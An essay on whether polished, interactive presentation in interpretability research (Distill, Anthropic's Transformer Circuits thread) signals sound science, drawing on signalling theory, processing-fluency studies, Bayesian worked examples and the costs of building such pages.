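# Design Polish and Interactive Presentation as Signals of Credibility in Interpretability Research

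## Distill, the Transformer Circuits thread and the style they share

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs, usually by studying its internal parts. A neural network is a very large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the system does its task well. Nobody designs the resulting computation, and nobody can simply read it off the numbers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare recovering it to working backwards from a compiled program to source code that people can read, and they call this work mechanistic interpretability.

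Some of the field's best-known results appeared in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal that ran from 2017 to 2021, and on the Transformer Circuits thread, a website where the AI company Anthropic has published interpretability research since December 2021. A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models, and a circuit, in this literature, is a group of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable step. Both venues' pages look different from ordinary scientific papers, with interactive figures, careful typography and long, patient explanations. Making such pages takes design skills that few researchers have. A reader may take the polish as a sign of careful science, and may be right, but often has little else to judge by.

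### Why the claims are hard to check

An interpretability researcher might report that a network contains a *feature*, a pattern of activity that researchers interpret as standing for a concept, such as God. Researchers choose the feature's name after looking at the texts that activate it. For real language models, there is no answer key to check that name against, whereas chemists can check a reported melting point with a thermometer.

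Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's survey from September 2026, recounts how researchers found the God feature in an artificially simple network of 512 neurons, and how closer observation then lowered expectations. A feature with that label might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Different teams also mapped the same model differently. The survey is second-hand, and its author compiled it as a personal reference, but the technical literature has the same trouble with names. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study connections that seem meaningful on inspection but are irrelevant or harmful to what the network does. They have to specify which of several definitions of "interference weights"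 they mean. They also acknowledge that Anthropic's researchers had earlier classed certain unused connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku as interference weights "without further evidence".

Some of this difficulty may be permanent. *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a March 2024 essay on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, argues that qualitative work may be more central to interpretability than researchers are used to in other fields. If so, readers will often have to judge from examples whether a label fits, and whoever arranges the examples will have a good deal of influence over what they decide.

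Specialists and non-specialists can judge the same result very differently. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, claimed in a post that the field had misread its standard evidence on neurons, and that most neurons in large language models have one main function. The blogger thezvi collected the reactions in *I Can See Everything*. One OpenAI employee thought people might remember the work as a major moment in scientific history. Another observer remarked that the loudest enthusiasts in his feed came from outside interpretability, while interpretability researchers thought the post was "fine". thezvi found the post long, repetitive and easy to give up on, so slick presentation doesn't obviously explain the excitement. But non-specialists had almost no way that week to tell a major result from a middling one.

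### From a journal to a laboratory's website

Shan Carter and Chris Olah, both then at Google Brain, launched *Distill* on 20 March 2017 in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind, YC Research and others. Carter and Olah (2017), in *Distill*, wrote that researchers were making interactive explanations of machine learning, but conventional venues could not carry them, so the work did not count as a "real" academic contribution. The new organization would offer a journal, prizes and software for building such articles. Nielsen (2017), in *Distill*, a member of the steering committee, hoped that readers would change models and test hypotheses inside the article. He also mentioned the conventional features of a journal, including a serial number, registration with the citation service CrossRef and a place in Google Scholar. The early articles were mostly expository. A companion post, OpenAI's *Distill*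 (2017), links to one on the settings of t-SNE (a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat page) and another on networks that generate handwriting.

The journal's closing statement, Distill (2021), describes it as an "adapter" between traditional and online publishing, through which authors could publish interactive articles in a form that a hiring committee could recognize. To protect that status, an earlier editorial, Distill (2018), limits what authors may submit, because readers might see an article as an "accompanying blog post" for a paper published elsewhere.

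This starting point runs against the present worry. By the founders' account, an interactive page in 2017 made research look *less* serious, and they borrowed authority for it from the form of the journal. (They later concluded that the loan had changed few institutions' minds.)

Between March 2020 and April 2021, Distill ran the Circuits thread, a series of articles on reverse-engineering a vision network called InceptionV1. On 2 July 2021, the editors announced a one-year hiatus that they said might become indefinite. The volunteers were burnt out and no longer believed that a journal was the right place for such articles. They advised authors to self-publish and left the journal's page template open for anyone to use.

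Anthropic's researchers took that advice within months. Anthropic explains that they would previously have submitted to Distill, but with the journal on hiatus they followed the example of David Ha, a researcher who had built websites for projects such as *World Models*. Olah was by then at Anthropic and is the corresponding author of the thread's first paper. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed, dates the first posts (some exercises and rough talks) to 17 December 2021 and the paper to 22 December.

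That paper covers transformers with at most two layers and without some standard parts. Later papers studied commercial models: Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in April 2026. A July 2026 paper argues that Claude keeps a small, privileged set of representations that it can report on and reason with, and a study of interference weights by Turner and colleagues followed in August. In the newest post, *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team long aimed for a full account of how networks work and has now turned towards research that can help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months.

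### Who reviews the work

Distill had reviewers, and editors who accepted or rejected papers. Each article had its own GitHub repository, and reviewers used its issue tracker to review the article. Readers could follow the exchange between author and reviewer, watch the draft change, and send corrections after publication.

The weakness of the arrangement was that editors were close to the authors and papers they judged. Distill had published 12 papers by August 2018, and many of the people involved knew one another. Editors coached authors on diagrams and prose, often for tens of hours, then had to rule on the same papers. They also wrote for the journal, which critics took as a sign that it existed to promote them. The editors brought in independent acting editors where interests conflicted, and held back several of their own articles that they thought valuable. By 2021 they doubted that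 journal review catches errors very well, and observed that reviewers worked far harder on the journal's discussion articles, where the review itself counted as a scientific contribution.

The Transformer Circuits thread has no such review process. Anthropic's researchers publish on Anthropic's site, and the company's description of the project doesn't mention referees or acceptance decisions. Colleagues do some editing. The byline of Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), a June note in *Circuits Updates*, lists Nick Turner, another Anthropic researcher, as editor.

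The thread has invited comments instead of using referees, an idea its authors took from Distill's discussion articles. Some papers end with remarks and replications by other researchers, and the September 2022 paper on superposition (the packing of more features into a network than it has neurons) has a long section of them. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, repeated parts of the experiments and got matching results. The DeepMind researchers also solved the smallest case exactly and found a type of solution that the paper's authors had not expected.

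A replication like that is worth more than most referee reports because somebody has rerun the experiment. But the authors chose the commenters, and they say they asked people with whom they had already discussed early results. None of the commenters could have blocked the paper. The replicated experiments used tiny networks that anyone can train, whereas outsiders cannot rerun experiments on the internals of Claude, which Anthropic does not release.

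The authors publish corrections. After the first paper appeared, they found that a bug in a library they had written had distorted one diagram. They posted the old and new plots and explained that the parts of their two-layer model interact more than the original had suggested.

They also post a lot of work they consider unfinished. Of the 55 entries that RSS Parrot lists up to July 2026, 19 are collections of short notes titled "Circuits Updates". Recent ones, including Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, open with a request to treat the contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". The warning is clear, but the notes appear on the same site and under the same banner as the major papers, and a reader who follows a link to the middle of the page misses it.

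### What is on a page

A paper on the thread opens with its authors, their affiliation and a date, much as a Distill article does. Distill also printed a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for scholarly articles, and the thread does not. Only Distill had referees, but apart from the DOI, a newcomer would find little at the top of the page to indicate this.

Below this is a single column of text, narrow enough to read comfortably, with a margin for notes and captions. A qualification can sit beside the sentence it concerns instead of at the end. Hovering over a citation or footnote mark opens a small box with the reference or explanation. In some of Anthropic's later papers, hovering over a feature's label shows the texts that activate the feature, which works as a kind of definition by example. These devices save the reader effort, but they also let a writer state a claim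 plainly and put the qualification in a hover box, where readers who don't hover won't see it.

Writers in this style design each diagram for a single argument. The favourite example of Distill's editors is the interactive diagram in Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works*, an article on a technique that speeds up the training of neural networks. The diagram conveys both the mathematics and Goh's intuition for it, and the editors say that building it showed him where his own thinking was incomplete. They conclude that a good explanation is an interface to an idea rather than a layer of polish. The editors are praising an article they published, but decoration alone could not have helped an author find gaps in his reasoning.

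Other figures work more like tools. A feature browser lets the reader page through many features and see what activates each one, while a printed paper would show a few that its authors picked. Anthropic's researchers built visualization and validation tools for *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025) to study attribution graphs, which show the features that contributed to one model output and the estimated influence between them. The graphs trace a "replacement model", a more readable stand-in for parts of the real network, and readers need to remember this however good the graphs look. The short note by Ayonrinde and Lindsey comes with code and an interactive demonstration on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring the insides of models.

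Distill's editors described reader engagement as a range that runs from reading, through interactive diagrams and notebooks of runnable code, to new experiments. By August 2018 more than 6,000 readers had opened a notebook, about 3% of those who viewed the articles that offered one. This suggests that the great majority formed their opinion from the page alone, although opening a notebook is not the same as checking a result, and some readers will have checked by other means.

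Papers in this style are also long. The thread's first paper runs from a summary of results through about two dozen headings to related work, comments, author contributions, notation and technical details. This length lets authors include what they would cut from a conference paper. It also means that few people read everything, and a long appendix can reassure readers who never open it.

The style has spread beyond Distill and the Transformer Circuits thread. Goodfire's page for *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) has a full table of contents, an atlas of neurons that readers can explore, an author contributions statement and a methods appendix.

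### Belief and the look of a page

*Production values* are the design effort visible in a publication: its typography, layout, custom figures, interactivity and edited prose. *Evidential quality* is how strongly the data and tests in a work support its claims. A work can have either without the other. For example, a beautifully designed page can describe an effect that does not exist. A *credibility signal* is a visible feature from which readers infer a quality they cannot observe directly. DOIs and famous laboratories' names are credibility signals, and production values may be too.

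A page's polish can justify some added confidence in its claims. If careful researchers also tend to take care over their figures, a well-made page is some evidence of careful research. An interactive figure can also let readers test a claim, and they have good reason to believe it more if it passes. The question is whether polish alone makes readers more confident than its value as evidence justifies.

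This matters more as the audience widens. Lindsey counts "legible public communication" about why AI systems misbehave among the growing demands on Anthropic's team, and the public can check far less than the specialists who read about two-layer transformers in 2021. There seems to be no published experiment that compares how readers of Distill or the thread respond to plain and polished versions of the same paper. The evidence comes from related cases, and how well it transfers depends on how closely those readers and pages resemble those of Distill and the thread.

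## When good design is evidence of good research: the theory

Readers might believe a polished page more for several reasons. Perhaps only careful researchers find the polish worth the effort. Perhaps an attractive, easy-to-read page simply feels more true. Or the page may contain more evidence than a plain paper would, in which case readers are right to believe it more. All of these can be true of the same page, but they have different implications for whether the extra belief is a mistake.

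### What a signal has to cost

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied employers who cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. Employers can see an applicant's education, which the applicant chooses and which takes money, time and effort. In his main example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer, and y units of education cost them y. The others are worth 2, and the same education costs them y/2. He assumes that education does not make anyone more productive.

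Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the threshold raises a worker's wage by 1. If the threshold is 1.5, the more productive workers reach it because it costs them only 0.75, while the less productive workers don't because it would cost them 1.5. The employer's guess that educated workers are worth 2 turns out to be correct, even though education made nobody more productive. Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the two groups equally well, and a higher one within that range only costs the productive workers more.

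The same condition applies to papers. Let c be the cost of polishing a paper and b the benefit to its authors, such as attention or job offers. Polish separates sound from unsound work only if c(sound) < b < c(unsound). If b is above both costs, everyone polishes, and if it is below both, nobody does.

An unsound paper may take more work to polish than a sound one. Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Honest signaling in academic publishing*, suggest that weak work may be harder to present as compelling research, much as it may be harder to write a good grant proposal for a bad idea. In interpretability, researchers whose label for a feature fits well can build a figure from almost any of the texts that activate the feature. If the label fits badly, they have to search for examples that match it. But much of the work is design and programming, which presumably takes about as long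 for a false claim as for a true one.

If the cost depends on the authors' budget instead, the condition becomes c(rich) < b < c(poor), and the signal separates rich authors from poor ones just as cleanly. Spence notes in a footnote that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because its cost may fall with one ability and not with another. A beautiful page could therefore be a reliable sign of money or design talent and carry no information about soundness. Tiokhin and colleagues' model predicts that, other things equal, well-funded scientists will send more weak work to high-ranking journals, because they can pay submission fees and pass chores to junior colleagues. They don't test this prediction.

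Spence reserves the word "signal" for things an applicant can change, and calls fixed attributes "indices". But he notes that house ownership works as an index even though people could in principle buy a house to impress a lender, because the house would cost far more than the loan is worth to them. Similarly, a Distill-style page may take a lone researcher with no design training more effort than it is worth. The page then gives readers roughly the same information as the author's affiliation.

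The meaning of a signal can also change as people learn its value. In the model from *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), people differ in what they would do without an audience to impress and in how easily they can do more of it. As the stakes rise, their behaviour reveals more about the second trait, which Frankel and Kartik call gaming ability, and less about the first. According to Distill's founders, interactive pages earned little academic credit in 2017, so anyone who built one probably cared about explaining the idea. If such pages now bring attention, more people have a reason to imitate the look, so it is weaker evidence of care. This extrapolates from a general model, but the direction seems right.

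### Who finds out that a signal was wrong

In Spence's model, employers learn after hiring how productive each worker is and revise their beliefs, so a misleading credential eventually loses its value. Readers of interpretability papers seldom get this feedback, because for real language models there is usually no known correct answer to check a paper's explanation against. Spence points out that a belief can also persist because no contrary data ever arrive.

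He describes another possibility that fits a laboratory's website rather well: everyone acquires the credential, so it conveys no information, but anyone who drops it is taken for a low-quality worker. If every major paper on a site uses the same handsome template, the template cannot help a reader choose between them, but readers might take a plain page among them as a sign of weaker research.

Referees can replace some of the missing feedback. In the publishing model of Tiokhin and colleagues, a high-ranking journal offers an extra benefit and accepts good papers more often than bad ones, while every submission has the same cost. To use invented numbers, if the extra benefit is 10 and the chances of acceptance are 60% and 20%, submitting a good paper is worth 6 on average and submitting a bad one is worth 2. Any submission cost between 2 and 6 then makes only good papers worth submitting.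 If the journal can't tell good papers from bad, both have the same chance of acceptance, and no shared cost can deter only the bad ones. A laboratory that publishes on its own site bypasses this screening, so the deterrent has to come from readers who notice errors or from costs that differ with quality.

Reputation could also keep signals honest. Spence deliberately left it out by assuming that applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so the cost of the signal takes its place. Anthropic's interpretability team, by contrast, has dozens of entries on one site and a good deal to lose. Tiokhin and colleagues note that repeated dealings can keep senders honest if deceivers get a bad reputation and lose later business. Receivers don't have to catch individual deceptions, because they can stop dealing with anyone who sends the signal suspiciously often. Reputation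 may well be a better reason to trust a paper on the Transformer Circuits thread than its figures are. But that reputation belongs to the authors, who would deserve the same trust if they posted a plain PDF.

A plain page isn't necessarily a bad sign, either. In *Signaling to Experts*, Kurlat and Scheuer (2019) model a job market in which employers differ in how well they can judge workers directly. Some of the best workers skip the credential and go to employers who can recognize them without it. An author who writes for a few dozen specialists may skip custom figures for the same reason.

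### Ease, beauty and belief

Readers may judge a polished page more favorably without inferring anything from the resources spent on it, contrary to what the theory so far assumes. One possible reason is the *halo effect*, the tendency to let one good quality raise one's rating of unrelated qualities, so that a reader who finds a page beautiful also rates its argument higher. A related idea is *processing fluency*, or how easily a person takes something in. Schwarz (2018), in *Of Fluency, Beauty, and Truth*, explains that people find an object more beautiful when it is easy to perceive, and a statement more believable when it is easy to process. Ease can therefore make the same thing seem both beautiful and true, even if the ease comes from something incidental. On this account, beauty and belief may rise together without either causing the other, whereas the halo effect requires the reader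 to like the page first.

In the classic experiment, reported in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white background in colours that were easy or harder to read. The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the harder-to-read ones true at chance level.

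Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, use Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives) to argue that if most of the statements a person has encountered are true, ease of processing is a reliable cue to truth. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, so a statement that feels easy is probably familiar, and most familiar statements are true. The argument is much weaker when the ease comes from a typeface, because a clear font makes a new falsehood as easy to read as a truth.

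People can also learn to reverse the habit of trusting what is easy to read. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which all the easy-to-read statements in a training phase were false and all the hard-to-read ones were true. Afterwards, participants judged hard-to-read statements true more often. Readers misled by a few polished papers might likewise come to treat polish as a warning.

In the first experiment of *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020), the contrast between text and background affected judgments of beauty much more than judgments of truth. The experiment varied this contrast and whether participants had already read a paraphrase of the statement. 264 people rated trivia statements on six-point scales, some for truth and others for beauty. High contrast raised the average beauty rating from 3.44 to 4.44, but the average truth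 rating only from 4.26 to 4.36. Reading a paraphrase beforehand raised the average truth rating from 4.09 to 4.52.

Participants who know they will rate beauty might stop reading the words, so in the second experiment, with 102 people, the question appeared only after the statement disappeared. Contrast raised truth ratings from 4.08 to 4.32 and beauty ratings from 2.82 to 4.10. The effect on truth ratings was larger than in the first experiment, but still much smaller than the effect on beauty ratings.

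Even the small effect of contrast on judged truth is in doubt. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two experiments and found no such effect, although participants read the high-contrast statements faster. They pooled their results with published studies and concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

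There is far more data on the effect of repetition. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies, with 31,184 participants, on the tendency to rate statements as truer when they have been seen before. Repetition may matter more than typography in long interpretability articles, because they can restate their main claim in the summary, the captions and the discussion.

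A reviewer in the peer review file for that meta-analysis objects that nobody has matched the two manipulations for how easy they make reading feel, so the results compare particular colours with particular repetitions. It is therefore too early to conclude that ease of understanding matters and ease of seeing doesn't. The same reviewer adds that ease is a valid sign of several things that go with truth, including coherence and agreement with what one knows. Readers err when they take ease from an incidental source, such as a print font, as a sign of these things.

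That distinction is hard to apply to Distill or the thread. A generous margin is incidental, but a step-by-step explanation may be easy to follow partly because the argument holds together, in which case the ease is informative. It may also be easy to follow because an editor has smoothed over a gap, and the two may feel the same to the reader.

Readers of these venues also usually know who wrote the page. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants judged a statement's truth partly by whether it came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source. Pictures that gave no evidence for a statement did not affect how true it seemed. Trivia and social media posts are very different from a forty-page paper on a language model, but if this result carries over, design may add little to a paper's credibility when readers know it comes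 from a famous laboratory.

### When the page contains more evidence

Signalling and fluency both concern what a reader infers from a page's appearance. An interactive page may also let the reader examine more of the evidence. If a feature's label is wrong, a reader who pages through hundreds of examples in a feature browser has a fair chance of noticing. It is therefore reasonable for a reader who looks and finds no mistake to become more confident in the label.

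Tiokhin and colleagues recommend disclosure for a similar reason. Reviewers often lack the information to judge a paper, so the authors propose open data, open materials and an end to word limits on methods and results. Disclosure can also satisfy Spence's condition, because showing hundreds of examples is riskier for authors whose label fits badly, as a reader may notice the poor fit. When it does, the presence of the browser gives even readers who never open it some reason to trust the label.

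That reassurance depends on other people opening it. Tiokhin and colleagues warn that checking adds to the work of review, and that people may settle for less reliable signals when checking takes too much work. Judging by Distill's figures on notebooks, most readers look only at the page itself. Authors also decide what the interactive figure includes. A slider that moves through twenty examples picked in advance shows no more than a printed grid of them would, even though using it feels like exploration.

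### How much polish should move a reader

Bayes' theorem puts all of this into one number, the likelihood ratio:

P(polished | sound) / P(polished | unsound)

The top of the ratio is the share of sound papers that have a polished design, and the bottom is the share of unsound papers that do. A reader who sees the polish multiplies their initial odds that the paper is sound by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 2 doubles them.

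In an invented example, 100 papers come from laboratories and 100 from independent researchers. The laboratories polish 80% of their papers and the independent researchers polish 5%, whether or not the work is sound.

Suppose first that 60% of the papers in each group are sound. Of the 120 sound papers, 51 have a polished design (48 from laboratories and 3 from independents). Of the 80 unsound ones, 34 do (32 and 2). Both shares are 42.5%, so the ratio is 1. Polish is strong evidence that a paper came from a laboratory, since 80 of the 85 polished papers did, but it is no evidence of whether the paper is sound.

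Now suppose that 80% of laboratory papers and 50% of independent ones are sound. On average, 66.5 of the 130 sound papers (51%) and 18.5 of the 70 unsound ones (26%) have a polished design, a ratio of about 1.9. A reader who doesn't know who wrote a polished paper should raise the probability that it is sound from 65% to 78%. But polish is evidence of soundness here only because it suggests that a laboratory wrote the paper. Laboratories polish sound and unsound work at the same rate, so once the reader knows that a laboratory wrote the paper, the ratio falls back to 1 and the probability that the paper is sound is 80% whether or not it is polished.

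This makes the worry about mistaking resources for evidence precise. Suppose a reader sees the laboratory's name, correctly settles on 80%, and then multiplies the odds by another 1.9 because of the polish. She ends up at about 89% because she has counted the laboratory twice.

Suppose instead that laboratories are selective, and polish 90% of their sound papers but only 50% of their unsound ones. A laboratory's sound papers are then 1.8 times as likely to be polished as its unsound ones, so polish is evidence even to a reader who knows the author. If 80 of 100 papers are sound, laboratories produce 72 sound polished papers and 10 unsound ones, so a polished paper has an 88% chance of being sound. Only 8 of the 18 plain papers are sound, or 44%. A reader who ignored the design would be making a mistake, while the reader who double-counted and arrived at 89% would be off by only about one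 percentage point.

Laboratories might be selective in this way if they gave their designers' time only to results that had survived internal criticism, or if they dropped a paper when building its figures exposed a flaw. Anthropic's habit of posting unfinished work as short notes is some evidence of such selection. But a laboratory could just as easily spend its design effort on the results that are most exciting or easiest to explain, and exciting results are not obviously the soundest.

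### What a test of conflation needs

A test of whether readers mistake polished design for good evidence has to vary the design and keep the content fixed. Readers should be randomly assigned to a polished or a plain page with the same claims, data, caveats and byline. If the plain page leaves out an interactive figure, its readers have less evidence, and any difference in belief may be reasonable. The plain page should instead show the same examples in a static form, such as a long table.

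The experimenters also have to ask about belief in the claim separately from liking, with a question such as "How likely is it that this feature responds to religious texts and little else?" Answers to "How good is this paper?" could also reflect opinions of other things, such as the typeface. Vogel and colleagues found that the same change in contrast shifted ratings of beauty by a full point and ratings of truth by a tenth of a point. An experiment that asked only for a general impression could therefore report a large effect of design when belief had hardly changed.

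It would help to include some claims known to be false, perhaps about a small network that researchers built to work in a particular way. Design that helps readers judge should raise belief in the true claims and lower it in the false ones. If it raises both equally, it is only making readers more credulous. Each reader should probably see only one version of the design. The reviewer of the repetition meta-analysis notes that repetition has a larger effect when people judge a mixture of repeated and new claims, and showing designs side by side could similarly exaggerate their effect.

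Even a clean finding that polish raises readers' trust would not by itself show that they trust polish too much. Random assignment breaks any link between polish and soundness, so inside the experiment the likelihood ratio is 1 and design should not affect readers' judgments. But participants don't know that, and may be applying a habit that serves them well among real papers, where the ratio could be 1.8. To establish that their trust is excessive, researchers would have to compare the size of the shift with the ratio among the papers participants actually read.

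## What these pages cost to make, and who can make them

Polish could be a sign of careful authors or only of well-funded ones, depending on how much it costs and who can pay for it. Nobody seems to have published what a Distill-style page cost to make. The best records are the recollections of Distill's editors and, for Anthropic, some author lists, job advertisements and a long interview.

### Fifty hours an article

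In their closing statement, Distill's editors wrote that they had given some early articles more than 50 hours of help each, on diagrams, writing style and the structure of the explanation. They did this unpaid, on top of their regular jobs, and thought it comparable to writing a short article of their own. In 2018, they had estimated 20 to 80 hours per article. If the 12 papers published by then had averaged 50 hours, the total would be 600 hours, or 15 full working weeks. These estimates are from memory and cover only the editors' time. The authors presumably spent much longer, but nobody seems to have recorded their hours.

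The founders had blamed the shortage of interactive articles on a lack of academic credit, but by 2021 the editors had decided that the main bottleneck was the effort and the unusual combination of scientific and design skill that the articles required. They were well placed to judge, since they had supplied much of the missing skill themselves. Their limits on submissions probably also kept the numbers down, since a researcher couldn't just submit a finished conference paper with better figures. There was no obvious shortage of people who wanted to explain machine learning. The journal's 2018 prize attracted 59 entries, several of them lecture series with many hours of material, and the editors fell behind in judging them.

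In 2018 the editors called being both coach and judge "paralyzing", and admitted that some authors had had slow, indecisive reviews. Their advice often came too late to change an article's foundations. An editor who joined early could contribute so much that the authors offered co-authorship. Accepting would have rewarded the editor's work, but the editor could then no longer judge the paper independently.

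By 2021 several volunteers had burnt out, which the editors blamed on these conflicting goals and on standards that nobody could sustain. They had never decided how much help they owed authors. They had already cut back on coaching, and their review process had become slower and more like an ordinary journal's.

It is hard to infer much about an author from a polished Distill article, because an editor may have designed some of the figures. But the editor's involvement is some reassurance about the content. A machine learning researcher who spends 50 hours on someone else's diagrams, which is more time than most referees spend on a paper, has to understand the claims behind them and has a fair chance of noticing if one is wrong.

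### Who builds the pages at Anthropic

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which extracted features from a one-layer transformer, has 24 authors. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) has 27. Shan Carter and Chris Olah, who launched Distill, are authors of both papers. The July 2026 paper on representations that Claude can report has 16 authors, according to Liang's (2026) reading-group summary, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

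These counts are a poor measure of design work because the lists also include people who trained models, ran infrastructure or led the team. The contribution statement in *Circuit Tracing* is more useful because it has a separate heading for the interactive graph interface, alongside headings for methodology, infrastructure, case studies and writing. The paper also thanks Anthropic's communications staff and 35 people who commented on an early draft.

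In *The Utility of Interpretability*, a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, Emmanuel Ameisen, the paper's first author, described how the team made its figures. The team first gathered experimental results and had people test them. Researchers then drew each illustration individually, without hiring an agency, starting on a whiteboard and ending in JavaScript, the programming language of interactive web pages. Colleagues with long experience in data visualization had built tools that let researchers without that experience lay out the boxes and arrows. Ameisen said he still spent "a good amount of time aligning arrows".

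One of the interviewers suggested that all this took about a month. Ameisen replied that it depended, and that this project was unusually large because the team was publishing two papers at once, one of them with ten case studies. He contrasted it with a later short update on a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. He had not worked on that update himself, but as far as he knew, the experiment and diagram together took a few days.

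The update was quick partly because the tools already existed. If tools take F hours to build and each page then takes m hours, the average time per page over n pages is F/n + m hours. Suppose, for illustration, that F is 1,000 and m is 20. A team that makes 50 pages averages 40 hours per page, while a researcher who builds the same tools for a single page spends 1,020. A laboratory can therefore produce its fortieth polished page with fairly little work, and an outsider who sees only that page may greatly overestimate the extra care that went into it.

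Anthropic's job advertisements show that it pays people to build such tools. Its advertisement for *Research Engineer, Interpretability* lists, as representative projects, an interactive visualization of attention between tokens (the words or word fragments that a model processes) and a pipeline for collecting petabytes of data on a model's internal activity, among others. Candidates should have at least five to ten years of experience building software, and the base salary is $315,000 to $560,000. The first duty in an earlier advertisement for the same position was to build infrastructure "for running experiments and visualizing results".

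At 2,000 working hours a year, 50 hours of such an engineer's time would cost between about $8,000 and $14,000 in base pay, which gives some idea of what Distill's volunteers were giving away. The total hours and budget for an Anthropic page remain unknown, so this figure isn't an estimate for one. Ameisen said, as part of a joke, that the team had spent "millions" and committed tens of people to research which found that Claude plans ahead, but he meant the research as a whole. Outsiders can't separate what Anthropic spent on finding the result from what it spent on explaining it.

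The spending seems to help with recruitment. Ameisen recalled a team meeting where someone asked who had joined at least partly because they found one of these papers compelling, and everyone raised a hand. The sample leaves out every reader who was unimpressed, but an employer competing for scarce researchers has a good reason to pay for figures whether or not they improve the science.

### When making a figure improves the research

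Time spent on design can help the science. Gabriel Goh found gaps in his own thinking while building his diagram of momentum, which carries part of each training step over into the next. According to Distill's editors, he had missed that momentum "flattens the spectrum of eigenvalues in surprising ways".

In this setting, an eigenvalue measures how steeply the error curves in one direction. Suppose the eigenvalues λ range from 1 to 100. With a step size of α, ordinary gradient descent (training by repeated small steps downhill) multiplies the remaining distance from the solution in each direction by |1 − αλ| at every step. At the best step size, α = 2/101, this factor is about 0.98 in the steepest and shallowest directions but close to 0 for eigenvalues near 50, so some directions converge much faster than others. With the best momentum settings, the long-run factor is 9/11, or about 0.82,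 in every direction. Reducing the distance to a hundredth in the slowest directions takes about 230 steps without momentum and a few dozen with it.

An author who works only with formulas for the best and worst cases can easily miss what happens in between. An interactive diagram has to compute every direction for whatever settings a reader picks, including ones the author never thought to try. Design could plausibly improve research this way, but this is one anecdote, and a rough plot on Goh's own computer might have taught him the same thing.

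Ameisen told Latent Space that Anthropic's graph interface took much more work than the interactive diagrams because the team does its research in it. He compared it to the software programmers use to write and inspect code. Researchers needed the interface to find the mechanisms.

The hand-drawn illustrations came after the findings, so drawing them can't have produced those findings, although it may have exposed a weak one. They also omit much of the evidence. Even after automatic pruning, an attribution graph typically has hundreds of features and thousands of connections, so the researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes" to make it readable. Ameisen and colleagues say this step is labour-intensive and probably loses information.

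The team tested its findings before drawing them, which is some evidence that it reserves polish for sound results. But Ameisen was describing his own project, and he didn't say how many results the team dropped at that stage. If it dropped almost none, readers learn little from the illustrations that they couldn't infer from the team's reputation.

### What has become cheaper

Distill's open template has provided the basic look, with its narrow column, margin notes and citation boxes, for free for years. David Ha and his collaborators used it with GitHub's page hosting to publish *World Models*. Distill's editors suggested VISxAI, a workshop on visual explanations of AI, to authors who still wanted a venue. But the template can't have saved much of the work, because Distill's own articles used it too and still needed tens of hours of help.

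In December 2021, Anthropic released PySvelte, a tool that let researchers run experiments in Python, the language most machine learning researchers use, and show the results in interactive web diagrams. That month, the company also published a description of Garcon, its in-house tool for examining large models. Outsiders could use PySvelte, but they would have had to build their own equivalent of Garcon and find a large model to use it on.

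A bigger change came on 29 May 2025 with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, Anthropic fellows mentored by Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, wrote a library that computes attribution graphs for openly available models. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built a web interface where visitors can generate a graph from a prompt, label its parts and share it. Researchers can also use the library to change a feature's value and observe how the model's output changes.

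The *circuit-tracer* library's page on PyPI, a software index, describes its browser interface as the same one used in the original papers. Anthropic's researchers did not release some of their other analysis tools, and they draw their finished illustrations separately. Ameisen called the public interface "messier" than those illustrations and thought outsiders did not need to produce "the full fancy render".

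Neuronpedia generates the graphs on demand and hosts them, so a researcher needs neither a server nor much web programming. A later update added experiments to the interface, so a user can suppress features grouped into a supernode and check whether the model's answer changes as the graph predicts. The same update points to a library from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, for training the required replacement models on modest hardware. Together, these tools remove a large part of F in the earlier formula for anyone who studies a supported model.

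AI coding tools probably reduce m, the cost of each new figure, more than any template did. A coding agent is a program that writes, runs and corrects code from instructions in ordinary language. It can do much of the work of turning a whiteboard sketch into working JavaScript, which in 2017 required a designer or researcher with both design and programming skills. In 2025 and 2026, coding agents also spread to fields far from software engineering, and Anthropic has surveyed 1,260 social scientists about their use of them.

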